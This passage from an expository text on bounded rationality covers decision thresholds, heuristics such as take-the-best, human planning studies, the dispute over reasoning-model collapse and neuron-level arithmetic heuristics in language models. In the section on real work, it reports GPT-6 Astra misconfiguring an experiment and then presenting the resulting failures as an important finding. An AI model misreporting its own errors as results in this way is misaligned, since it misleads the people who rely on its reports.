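The formulas assume that more time brings more evidence and that the evidence favors the correct answer on average. If it favors the wrong answer instead, with *v* = −1, the thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 give error rates of 88.1%, 98.2% and 99.75%. Raising the threshold then makes the decider wrong more often and also more confident.

Most tasks mix good evidence with bad. If one problem in ten is misleading in this way and the rest are normal, the overall error rates are 19.5%, 11.4% and 10.2%. No threshold can bring them below 10%. Someone who saw only the first two figures might conclude that raising the threshold further would remove the remaining errors.

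Combining several people's evidence has the same limit. Srivastava and Leonard's analysis implies that with a threshold of 3, two people who pool all their evidence would reduce the error rate from 0.25% to about 0.0006% without taking longer. But this works because the noise in each person's evidence is independent. If both have the same misleading evidence, pooling it makes them more likely to reach the wrong answer.

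KataGo's ring weakness is a case of this, since the same network judged every extra position that the program searched.

### The value of another step of thought

A threshold is enough for a single repeated choice, but a planner or chess player also has to decide what to think about. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action with a value. That value is the expected worth of the action the solver would choose after the computation, minus the expected worth of the action it would choose now, minus the loss from the delay. If no available computation has a positive value, the solver should stop thinking and act.

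Suppose move A is worth 10, and move B is worth either 14 or 2 with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so a solver that had to act now would choose A. A computation that revealed B's exact worth would let the solver take B half the time, for 14, and A the other half, for 10. The average would be 12, so the computation is worth running if the time it takes lowers the payoff by less than 2. A computation has value only if it could change the choice. If B could only be worth 9 or 7, revealing its exact worth would have no value, because the solver would choose A either way.

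Calculating these values exactly can take more effort than the original problem, which was Simon's objection to Stigler's rational car buyer. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as considering only one computation at a time. This can make a solver stop too soon. Suppose two computations could each raise or lower the estimate for B by 1.5. Neither alone can lift it from 8 to above 10, so each seems worthless. But a quarter of the time both would raise it, to 11, and B would be the better move. If each computation reduces the payoff by 0.1, a solver that runs one, and runs the other only if the first raises the estimate, does slightly better on average than one that stops immediately.

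### Resource rationality

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied this reasoning to the human mind in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). On their view, which they call *resource rationality*, the best of the methods a mind can carry out is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the time and effort it takes. A rule of thumb that leads to some mistakes can therefore be the rational choice if avoiding them would take more time or effort than it is worth.

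Critics object that nobody can observe how much weight a person gives to thinking time, so a theorist can choose that weight afterwards to make any behaviour look optimal. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, every threshold above zero is optimal for some weighting of time against error. With the drift rate *v* and noise *s* both set to 1, a threshold of 1 is optimal if a unit of time counts 0.18 times as much as an error, and a threshold of 2 is optimal if it counts 0.03 times as much.

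To answer this objection, the theorist can estimate the weight a person gives to time in one situation and use it to predict their behaviour in another. If that weight is 0.18, halving the strength of the evidence should make the person lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.68. Their mean time should fall from 0.76 to 0.44, and their error rate should rise from 12% to 34%. Someone who took longer over the harder problems would contradict the prediction. This method answers the objection only if the theorist doesn't then change something else, such as the list of methods the person could have used.

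### Experiments on human planning

People adjust how they think when time is short. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden in on-screen boxes that participants opened with a mouse, which let the researchers record what they looked at and in what order. With a limit of 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method. They tended to compare all the gambles on one payoff before turning to another, whereas people with more time were more likely to assess one gamble as a whole.

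That change makes sense because someone who assesses whole gambles one by one may run out of time before reaching the best one, whereas comparing all four on the most likely payoff gives at least a rough ranking. In the researchers' computer simulations, simple rules did better under severe time limits than an interrupted attempt at the full calculation.

Other shortcuts adapt less well. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) taught people a maze of six states. In each state, participants could press one of two keys to move to another state, and they gained or lost a known number of points with every move. They then planned sequences of several moves. With eight moves there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences, and ruling out one of the two opening moves removes half of them.

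People tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it included a large loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 points depending on the group. This saves a lot of work, but it misses sequences in which the loss leads to something better. Losing 70 points and then winning 140, for example, is better than winning 20 twice. Huys and colleagues found that people kept pruning in this way even when doing so lost them many points. That is hard to explain as a careful balance of effort and reward in each case, though the habit may be useful on average in ordinary life.

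In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied how planning changes with skill in a variant of noughts and crosses where players try to get four in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a heuristic search program to people's moves and used it to estimate how far ahead each person planned. The program scores positions by the patterns on the board, sometimes overlooks a pattern, and searches further along sequences of moves that seem promising. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in data from more than a million users of a mobile app. The depth estimates are inferred from moves, but the program also predicted response times and eye movements, which makes the estimates more believable. Stronger players also remembered positions more accurately, so some of their advantage came from seeing the board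 better.

More effort helps little if a person has set the problem up badly. Hélie and Pizlo describe a puzzle in which water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must find when they covered half of it. Many people try to write an equation for the growth from the first day and fail. Working backwards from the full lake shows that the answer is day 59. The setup also matters in the travelling salesperson problem, where people quickly draw short tours by grouping nearby cities. They struggle when the distances no longer match positions on a map, because the grouping stops working.

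### Longer reasoning in language models

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The reasoning can run to tens of thousands of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. The number of tokens is a rough measure of how long the model spent reasoning.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1, which writes long reasoning, with V3, which doesn't. The reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when both had the same total number of tokens and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics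 competition, and their advantage was larger on the 2025 problems.

This could mean that long reasoning helps more on harder problems. But people had found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that some of the older problems had been in the models' training data, which would have hidden the benefit of reasoning. They therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control:

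- The Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* discs.
- A checkers puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces swap ends along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- A river crossing for pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present.
- A blocks problem like the one that defeats simple means-ends analysis.

Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed almost completely, although the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before failing.

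Claude's written reasoning gives some idea of why. On easy puzzles, it often contained a correct solution early, followed by more attempts, many of them wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four discs, later attempts were generally no better than earlier ones, and often worse. With five to seven discs, later attempts were slightly better. With eight or more, almost no attempts were right at any point, and the model often settled on an early wrong answer.

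Revising can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the first attempt is right. If each revision corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and replaces a right answer with a wrong one 5% of the time, accuracy after many revisions settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, wherever it started. Revising therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 80% on a problem where the first attempt is right half the time, but lowers it from 90% to 80% where the first attempt is right 90% of the time. More reasoning helps without limit only if the AI rarely abandons a right answer and, in the drift-diffusion model's terms, only if the extra steps add real evidence.

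Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew harder, but became shorter again near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though it was usually far below the length limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. These puzzles had solutions that a correct procedure would find, so careful work would have helped. Stopping early makes more sense when further thought won't help, as with a choice for which there is no evidence.

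### The dispute over the collapse

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's strongest point is that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure.

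Those results should be thrown out, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a solvable version of the puzzle, with three pairs and a boat for two. That version can be solved in eleven crossings, and the model typically made an illegal move after about four. The same model was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle is rarer on the web at these sizes, so the model had seen fewer examples. A puzzle's difficulty for a model may depend as much on familiarity as on the number of possibilities to search.

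Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tests measured how much a model could write out. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the 4,095 moves for twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen discs would exceed the limit of 64,000. But most models' accuracy collapsed before nine discs, and listing the moves for nine takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models stopped early without being forced to by the limit. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

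Small slips could also produce a sudden collapse. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, a model will write the five-disc solution correctly 73% of the time, the eight-disc solution 8% of the time, and the ten-disc solution less than once in 25,000 attempts. Lawsen questions this kind of argument because it assumes that a model cannot detect and adapt to its own limits. The argument also doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on a twelve-disc puzzle but after more than 100 on a ten-disc one, since a constant rate of slips would not make longer puzzles go wrong sooner.

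Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a firm figure. This shows that the models could produce the right procedure, but Shojaee and colleagues have better evidence on whether the models could carry it out themselves. When they put the procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

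Together, the tests suggest that the models struggled with the Tower of Hanoi because they had trouble carrying out a long routine, and a better heuristic for choosing moves would not have fixed that. A computer running the short program doesn't have this trouble. "Collapse" fairly describes what happened when these models wrote out every move, but the tests are poor evidence of a general limit on reasoning.

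The blocks results have a separate flaw. The instructions were to find the shortest solution, but any valid solution counted as correct. Finding a shortest solution is much harder, as Helmert and Röger's work on optimal planners showed, so a model that followed the instructions may have put effort into shortening its solution for no extra credit.

### Newer models and real work

Models have since become much better at other puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. The model also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so it was not succeeding by trying everything. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with Slay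 the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

These results show that language models can plan through many dependent steps. In both tests, however, the model receives the result of each action before choosing the next, which gives it new evidence that it may not get from only rereading its own reasoning. The results therefore don't show how well the same models would write out thousands of Tower of Hanoi moves without a program.

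Open-ended work seldom provides such clear feedback. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models it tested met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

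In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would have made the false finding look more certain, but reading a few of the failed runs to see why they had stopped could have caught the mistake.

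A first attempt is sometimes good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that job.

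## Deciding from a few cues

People often have to make judgements they can't check, such as which of two unfamiliar cities is larger or whether a customer will come back. They can only go by *cues*, facts that tend to accompany the right answer. A heuristic for combining cues produces the answer itself, so any error it makes is an error in the judgement. Some psychologists have documented these mistakes, while others have found that simple rules can predict better than methods that use every available cue.

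### Systematic errors in judgement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began cataloguing these mistakes in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described three heuristics:

- *Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People tend to think that K is more common as the first letter of an English word than as the third, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In ordinary text it is the other way round.
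- *Representativeness* means judging how likely something is to belong to a group by how closely it resembles a typical member. A shy, tidy man may sound like a librarian, but there are far more farmers than librarians, and people tend to forget this.
- *Anchoring* means starting from a number and adjusting it too little, as the ACT-R model of intelligence analysts did.

In one anchoring experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The students probably had time for only a few multiplications and guessed the rest. Multiplying the first three numbers gives 336 in descending order and 6 in ascending order, and the group with the lower starting point guessed lower.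 Both medians were far too low, whereas random errors would have left them close to the right answer.

Tversky and Kahneman thought these heuristics were generally useful, but they chose problems on which a heuristic leads to the wrong answer. Such problems are good for finding out which heuristic people use, but they are a poor measure of how often it misleads people in daily life. Hertwig and Pachur (2015), in *Heuristics, History of*, add that the descriptions were vague. Representativeness, for example, came without a formula for resemblance, so nobody could calculate in advance what answer it would give.

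### Take-the-best

From the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote heuristics as exact procedures and tested how well they predicted real facts. The best known is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. It decides which of two objects has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. Each cue is a yes-or-no fact, and "yes" points to the larger object. The procedure is:

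1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If one object has the cue and the other doesn't, choose the one that has it and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the cue with the next highest validity. If no cue separates the objects, guess.

The *validity* of a cue is the number of correct choices it would give, divided by the number of pairs it separates. Suppose a person knows that cities A, B, C and D are in order from largest to smallest population, and that only A and C have a team in the top football league. This cue separates four pairs. It is right about A and B, A and D, and C and D, but wrong about B and C, so its validity is 75%.

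The harm from stopping early, if any, depends on how much the remaining cues matter. Suppose an object's true score is the sum of the weights of the cues it has, and the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If take-the-best checks the cues in that order, it always chooses the object with the higher score. An object with the first cue scores at least 8, and an object without it scores at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If both objects have the first cue, or neither does, the second cue outweighs the last two in the same way, and the third outweighs the fourth.

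With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the cues that take-the-best ignores can together outweigh the one it uses. If one object has only the first cue and the other has the remaining three, take-the-best chooses the first object, although it scores 5 and the other 9. Such cases may be rare. Four cues allow 16 different objects, which make 120 pairs. Take-the-best chooses the lower-scoring object in 7 of these pairs, and the scores are equal in another 3. But someone who uses it mostly on those 7 pairs will usually be wrong.

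### Why ignoring information can help

One problem with adding up weighted cues is that someone has to find the weights. *Multiple regression*, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights that best fit a set of past cases. When there are few cases, it also fits their accidental features, which won't recur in new cases. Statisticians call this *overfitting*.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000 and used them to predict the temperature on other days. Curves with more adjustable numbers always fitted the sample better, but the best predictions came from a curve with only five.

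The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* measures how much the method's predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is variation in the outcome that no method can predict. A method can have bias in this sense without any faulty reasoning.

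*Tallying* is a heuristic that gives every cue the same weight and chooses the object with more cues in its favour. Suppose the true weight of one cue is 1.2. Tallying always sets it to 1, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is zero. Another method estimates the weight from *n* past cases, and its estimates average 1.2 with a variance of 1/*n*. Its average squared error is 0.1 with 10 cases, 0.04 with 25, and 0.01 with 100. Tallying has the smaller error only with fewer than 25 cases, because extra cases reduce the variance of the estimate but don't change the bias of the fixed weight.

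Take-the-best also reduces variance by judging each cue separately and ignoring overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that recalculates the validity of each remaining cue, using only the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. Although the greedy version fits past cases better, take-the-best often predicts new cases more accurately.

Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which each cue outweighs all the later ones together, as with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Take-the-best has no bias there, but its greedy version predicted better because it had lower variance. So even if a rule is proven to agree with the weighted sum, someone who has to learn the order of the cues from a few examples may not predict well with it.

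### Tests on real data

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared these methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the data and made predictions about the other half. Take-the-best was right about 71% of the time, tallying 69% and multiple regression 68%, although regression had fitted the first half best. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. Gigerenzer and Brighton call results like this *less-is-more effects*, meaning that beyond some point extra information or computation lowers accuracy, even if it takes no time or effort.

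Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) then compared take-the-best with more powerful methods, including a neural network, on the populations of cities. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they all learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain that this test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

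A larger comparison was less favourable. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 data sets from subjects such as biology, sport and economics. The methods again learned from half of the objects and compared pairs from the other half:

| Method | How it decides | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights and adds all the cues | 74.7% |
| CART | Learns a decision tree | 74.6% |
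| Take-the-best | Uses the first cue that separates the objects | 74.3% |
| Single cue | Always uses the same cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | Counts the cues in favour of each object | 72.5% |

Here, using more information helped slightly. Perhaps the most surprising result is that relying on a single cue lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

The ranking of methods changed when data were scarce. Şimşek and Buckmann found that tallying was generally the most accurate method after very few examples. Hertwig and Pachur describe a similar result from 19 data sets, where tallying was best after learning from two objects and take-the-best after three to ten. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) extends the comparison to predicting amounts instead of choosing between two objects. On 60 data sets, giving all the cues equal weights routinely beat the leading regression methods, especially with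 few cases to learn from.

Tallying can be learned quickly because it requires only the direction in which each cue points. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time. After one example, a learner has an 80% chance of having its direction right, so the learner's next choice is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. By Şimşek and Buckmann's formula, this probability rises to about 74% after three examples and 77% after five. The maximum for this cue is 80%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few examples.

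### Between a rule and a full calculation

In a less-is-more effect, a simple rule beats a particular complex method, but some third method might beat both. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found such a third method in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018). In Bayesian inference, a reasoner begins with a *prior*, an assumption about what is likely, and adjusts it as data arrive. A stronger prior takes more data to change.

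Parpart and colleagues built a model whose prior favours equal weights. With the weakest possible prior, it gives the same answers as ordinary regression. As the prior grows infinitely strong, the weights become equal regardless of the data, and the model becomes tallying. In a second model, a strong enough prior removes the effect of overlap between cues, which leads to take-the-best. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme.

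The earlier example shows why. With 25 cases, the fixed weight of 1 and the estimated weight each have an expected squared error of 0.04. Averaging them halves the bias of the first and the random variation of the second, so the squared bias and the variance each fall to 0.01, for a total of 0.02. On this account, heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions are roughly true, and discarding information entirely is never the best option for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

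Heuristics can still be useful, because people and programs have limited computing power, and finding the right compromise takes data and effort too. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, also object that the analysis covers only a few basic heuristics and assumes that the reasoner knows every possible outcome. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) claims more broadly that Bayesian and ecological accounts are both special cases of one optimization, and that this resolves their thirty-year debate. But even if one formula covers both, someone still has to find out which assumptions fit a particular problem.

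### No method is best everywhere

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* of 1996 shows that learning methods cannot avoid making some assumption. If every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, all learning methods are, on average, equally accurate on cases they have not seen.

Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must predict the next two. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely whatever came before, any prediction gets one of the two answers right on average, so a neural network, take-the-best and a coin toss would do equally well.

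The theorem therefore rules out a method that is better than the rest in every possible world. It applies to complicated methods as much as to simple ones, so it gives no reason to prefer heuristics. Some methods can still work better than others in practice, because real patterns are far from equally likely. Large cities tend to have football teams, for example, and tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's. A method can outperform another across a huge range of real problems if those problems share a structure that it exploits.

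The theorem also applies to testing several methods on past cases and keeping the best one. This procedure is itself a learning method, and it works only if new cases resemble the old ones.

### When relying on a fallible rule is rational

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where it is used. Take-the-best can therefore be rational for comparing cities but not for comparing something else. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments mostly compared people's answers with a rule of logic or probability, whereas ecological rationality is about success at the task. This is one reason the two groups could accept many of the same results and still disagree about how rational people are.

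The two standards can conflict. Suppose someone uses take-the-best but skips any cue whose value they don't know for one of the options. The first cue favours A over C, but its value for B is unknown. The second favours B over A, but its value for C is unknown. The third favours C over B. The person will judge that A is larger than C, C is larger than B, and B is larger than A. These judgements cannot all be true, even if the procedure is usually more accurate than any other the person could use in the time available.

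The philosopher David Thorstad defends such a person in *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024). Following Simon, Thorstad argues that theories of bounded rationality should mainly assess how people inquire. On this view, a way of inquiring is rational if its expected results are good, given the limits of the person using it. A good procedure can therefore produce a false or inconsistent belief, just as a good medical treatment can fail to cure a patient. A critic who calls the shortcut excusable but still irrational expects people to use a better method when none is available to them. Thorstad's defence doesn't make the contradictory judgements true, so someone who notices the contradiction has a reason to think again, if there is time.

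In *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings* (2007), the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gives another reason to rely on heuristics. He argues that a heuristic fails under particular conditions and in a particular direction. People can therefore learn where it fails, and correct for the error or switch to another rule. For example, the students who estimated the product guessed far too low in both orders, so anyone who knows about anchoring can raise such an estimate.

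Wimsatt also used this idea to find mistakes in science. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups over others, and in most of them its effect looked weak. Many of the models assumed that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences that selection could act on. Wimsatt traced this shared assumption to the common heuristic of simplifying the surroundings of whatever one is studying.

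People can correct a systematic error only if they look for it and have right answers to compare with. The Go program KataGo misjudged rings of stones in the same way every time, yet researchers found the weakness only by training another program to beat it. An opponent can also exploit a systematic error more easily than a random one.

### Knowing which environment one is in

A more basic objection to ecological rationality is that people have to know which environment they are in before they can choose a suitable heuristic. If they use another rule to make this choice, they need a reason to trust that rule too.

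Gigerenzer and Brighton report early findings that tallying does well when there are no more than ten examples per cue, when the cues overlap, and when the cues together explain at most half of the variation in the outcome. The first condition is easy to check by counting the examples. Judging the overlap takes some data, and judging how predictable the outcome is takes more.

Feedback can also help people choose a rule. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) had people make repeated choices between companies and told them each time whether they were right. People gradually moved towards the rule that worked best, which was take-the-best in one environment and a weighted sum in another. They did not need to be able to describe the environment, so choosing a rule need not require a further rule for making that choice, and so on endlessly. However, the learning took many trials, and it would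 not have worked if the environment had kept changing or the feedback had come too late.

### Simple rules in assistive agents

In *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026) used simple rules to help an AI agent work with a partner it had never met. The agent and a simulated human do tasks such as making breakfast in a simulated home, without talking to each other. The agent has to guess what the human will do next so that they don't both reach for the same thing.

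It makes these guesses with *fast-and-frugal trees*. Each tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Every action, such as picking up a book, has its own tree, which predicts whether the human is about to do it. The questions concern things like the human's last two actions, their position and what they are holding. A small decision tree then combines the results into one prediction. After training on 1,000 records of other agents' actions, the trees were right 85% of the time.

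The agent uses these predictions in a logical planner, along with a language model, GPT-4o mini, that predicts the next household task. With both, the agent needed an average of 26.8 steps over 100 daily routines. The trees reduced the number of steps less than the language model did. The agent needed about 1.1 times as many steps without the trees, 1.3 times as many without the task predictions, and 1.4 times as many without either.

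The agent could recover from a wrong prediction because the trees only guided its plan, which it could revise after its next observation. In one example, the human took a slice of bread that the agent had planned to pick up. The agent saw this and went to fetch the cutlets instead.

The human in these tests was a program whose preferences the researchers had written, so real people may be harder to predict. Dodampegama and Sridharan also didn't compare the trees with another method trained on the same records, so their results show that a simple predictor can be useful with little data, but not that it is the best available.

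Fu and Sridharan built a different agent, which works out what people mean by unclear requests. It scores each object on three cues: how well it fits the previous action, how recently it came up, and how well it matches the user's habits. It then adds the scores with different weights, a variant of tallying. In one example, the agent hears only "Could you switch on" from a user who has just had a book put on the table. With weights of 0.40 for fit, 0.15 for recency and 0.45 for habits, the lamp scores 0.40 × 0.475 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.42. The television scores 0.24 and the microwave 0.19, so the agent switches on the lamp. If no object had been clearly ahead, the agent could have asked.

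On 3,000 unclear commands, the agent chose the right object 62.7% of the time when it wasn't allowed to ask. GPT-5.1 scored 30.9% with the same history of each user's behaviour, and 35.9% when a logic program first removed impossible choices. When the agent could ask, it did so for 26.6% of commands and chose correctly for 72.7% of the rest. However, the researchers built the test so that each user had consistent habits, which suits a method that looks for habits. The agent is also more complex than its final sum, because it measures habits with a library of 2,508 combinations of object features.

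Fu and Sridharan also tested what happens when the agent is wrong about its environment. When they gave it another user's history, its accuracy fell to 16.0%, below the 26.4% it achieved with no history. Letting it ask questions might not solve this, because it asks only when the top two scores are close, and the wrong history can put the wrong object far ahead.

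## Rules of thumb inside language models

A language model's rules of thumb form during training and exist only as numbers in a network, so they are much harder to see than the questions in a fast-and-frugal tree. Researchers have to find the rules by examining the network or infer them from its mistakes.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*, small units that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. When a neuron responds, it raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. The model then picks a token with a high score.

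In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must pick 158 from about a thousand candidates in one step.

To find which parts of the model produce the answer, the researchers ran it on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the activity of one part. They then ran it on 226 − 68 with the recorded activity swapped in. If the swap made the correct answer, 158, much less likely, that part helped produce it. A few components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right.

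Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to sums in which both numbers are the same. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. They call the collection a *bag of heuristics* because the rules work separately and in no particular order.

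A few rough rules can pick out an exact answer. Suppose that, besides the neuron for 150 to 180, one neuron favours answers ending in 8 and another favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. With made-up scores, the main candidates for 226 − 68 compare as follows:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
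| 168 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 178 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 155 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

None of the three rules performs the subtraction, but only 158 satisfies them all. In a real model, many more neurons contribute, and each adds only a little to a candidate's score. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score, so small contributions build up quickly. If two candidates start with equal scores and ten neurons each add 0.5 to one of them, that candidate becomes *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

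Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. The model still solved many of the covered sums because other rules also supported the right answer.

### How a wrong answer wins

The answers 158, 168 and 178 all score 2.0 if the remainder neuron in the example does not activate. A small contribution from an unrelated neuron then determines which scores highest, and the model may output 168.

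Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules covered them. But the neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score on those sums. For example, a neuron might fail to activate on a sum that its rule should cover, or raise the right answer's score only a little. The difference was small, so it explains only part of the failures.

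These heuristics produce an answer directly rather than guide a search for one. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a solver can catch a wrong set of digits by doing the addition, but a model that answers 168 in one step has no such check. It can add one by writing out the subtraction digit by digit or using a calculator.

### The same neurons in symbols, stories and code

Models often solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications when they appeared as Python code, 75% as bare symbols, and 65% as word problems. It might have separate mechanisms for each form, or use the same mechanisms less successfully in some.

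In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested these explanations on three Llama 3 models. They identified the most important neurons for each form separately and found a small group that all three forms shared. Disabling this group badly damaged the models' arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then looked for pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one form but not in another. They copied only the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Division gave less consistent results. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

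This is strong evidence that the forms share mechanisms. It is weaker evidence about what causes the failures, because the copied activity already favours the right answer. The experiment shows which neurons behaved differently in the failed run, but not why changing the wording affected them.

These models are old by 2026 standards, and most are small. Naganna and colleagues used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest in the 2024 study had 70 billion. The best evidence from a commercial model is Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found one path for the rough size of a sum and another for its exact final digit. This resembles the combination of ranges and remainders in Llama. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also several generations old. None of these studies examines the inner workings of a current reasoning model, which can write out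 its calculations before it answers. Nikankin and colleagues add that models might work differently if they read numbers one digit at a time.

### Planning without familiar words

Researchers can't inspect the neurons of most leading models, but they can change a problem and see whether performance changes. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used this approach in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* to test how much models depend on familiar words when they plan.

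One test of planning by language models used 45 newly written tasks in each of eight domains, including blocks, lifts and deliveries. Each model received a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write the whole plan without tools, and a separate program checked every step.

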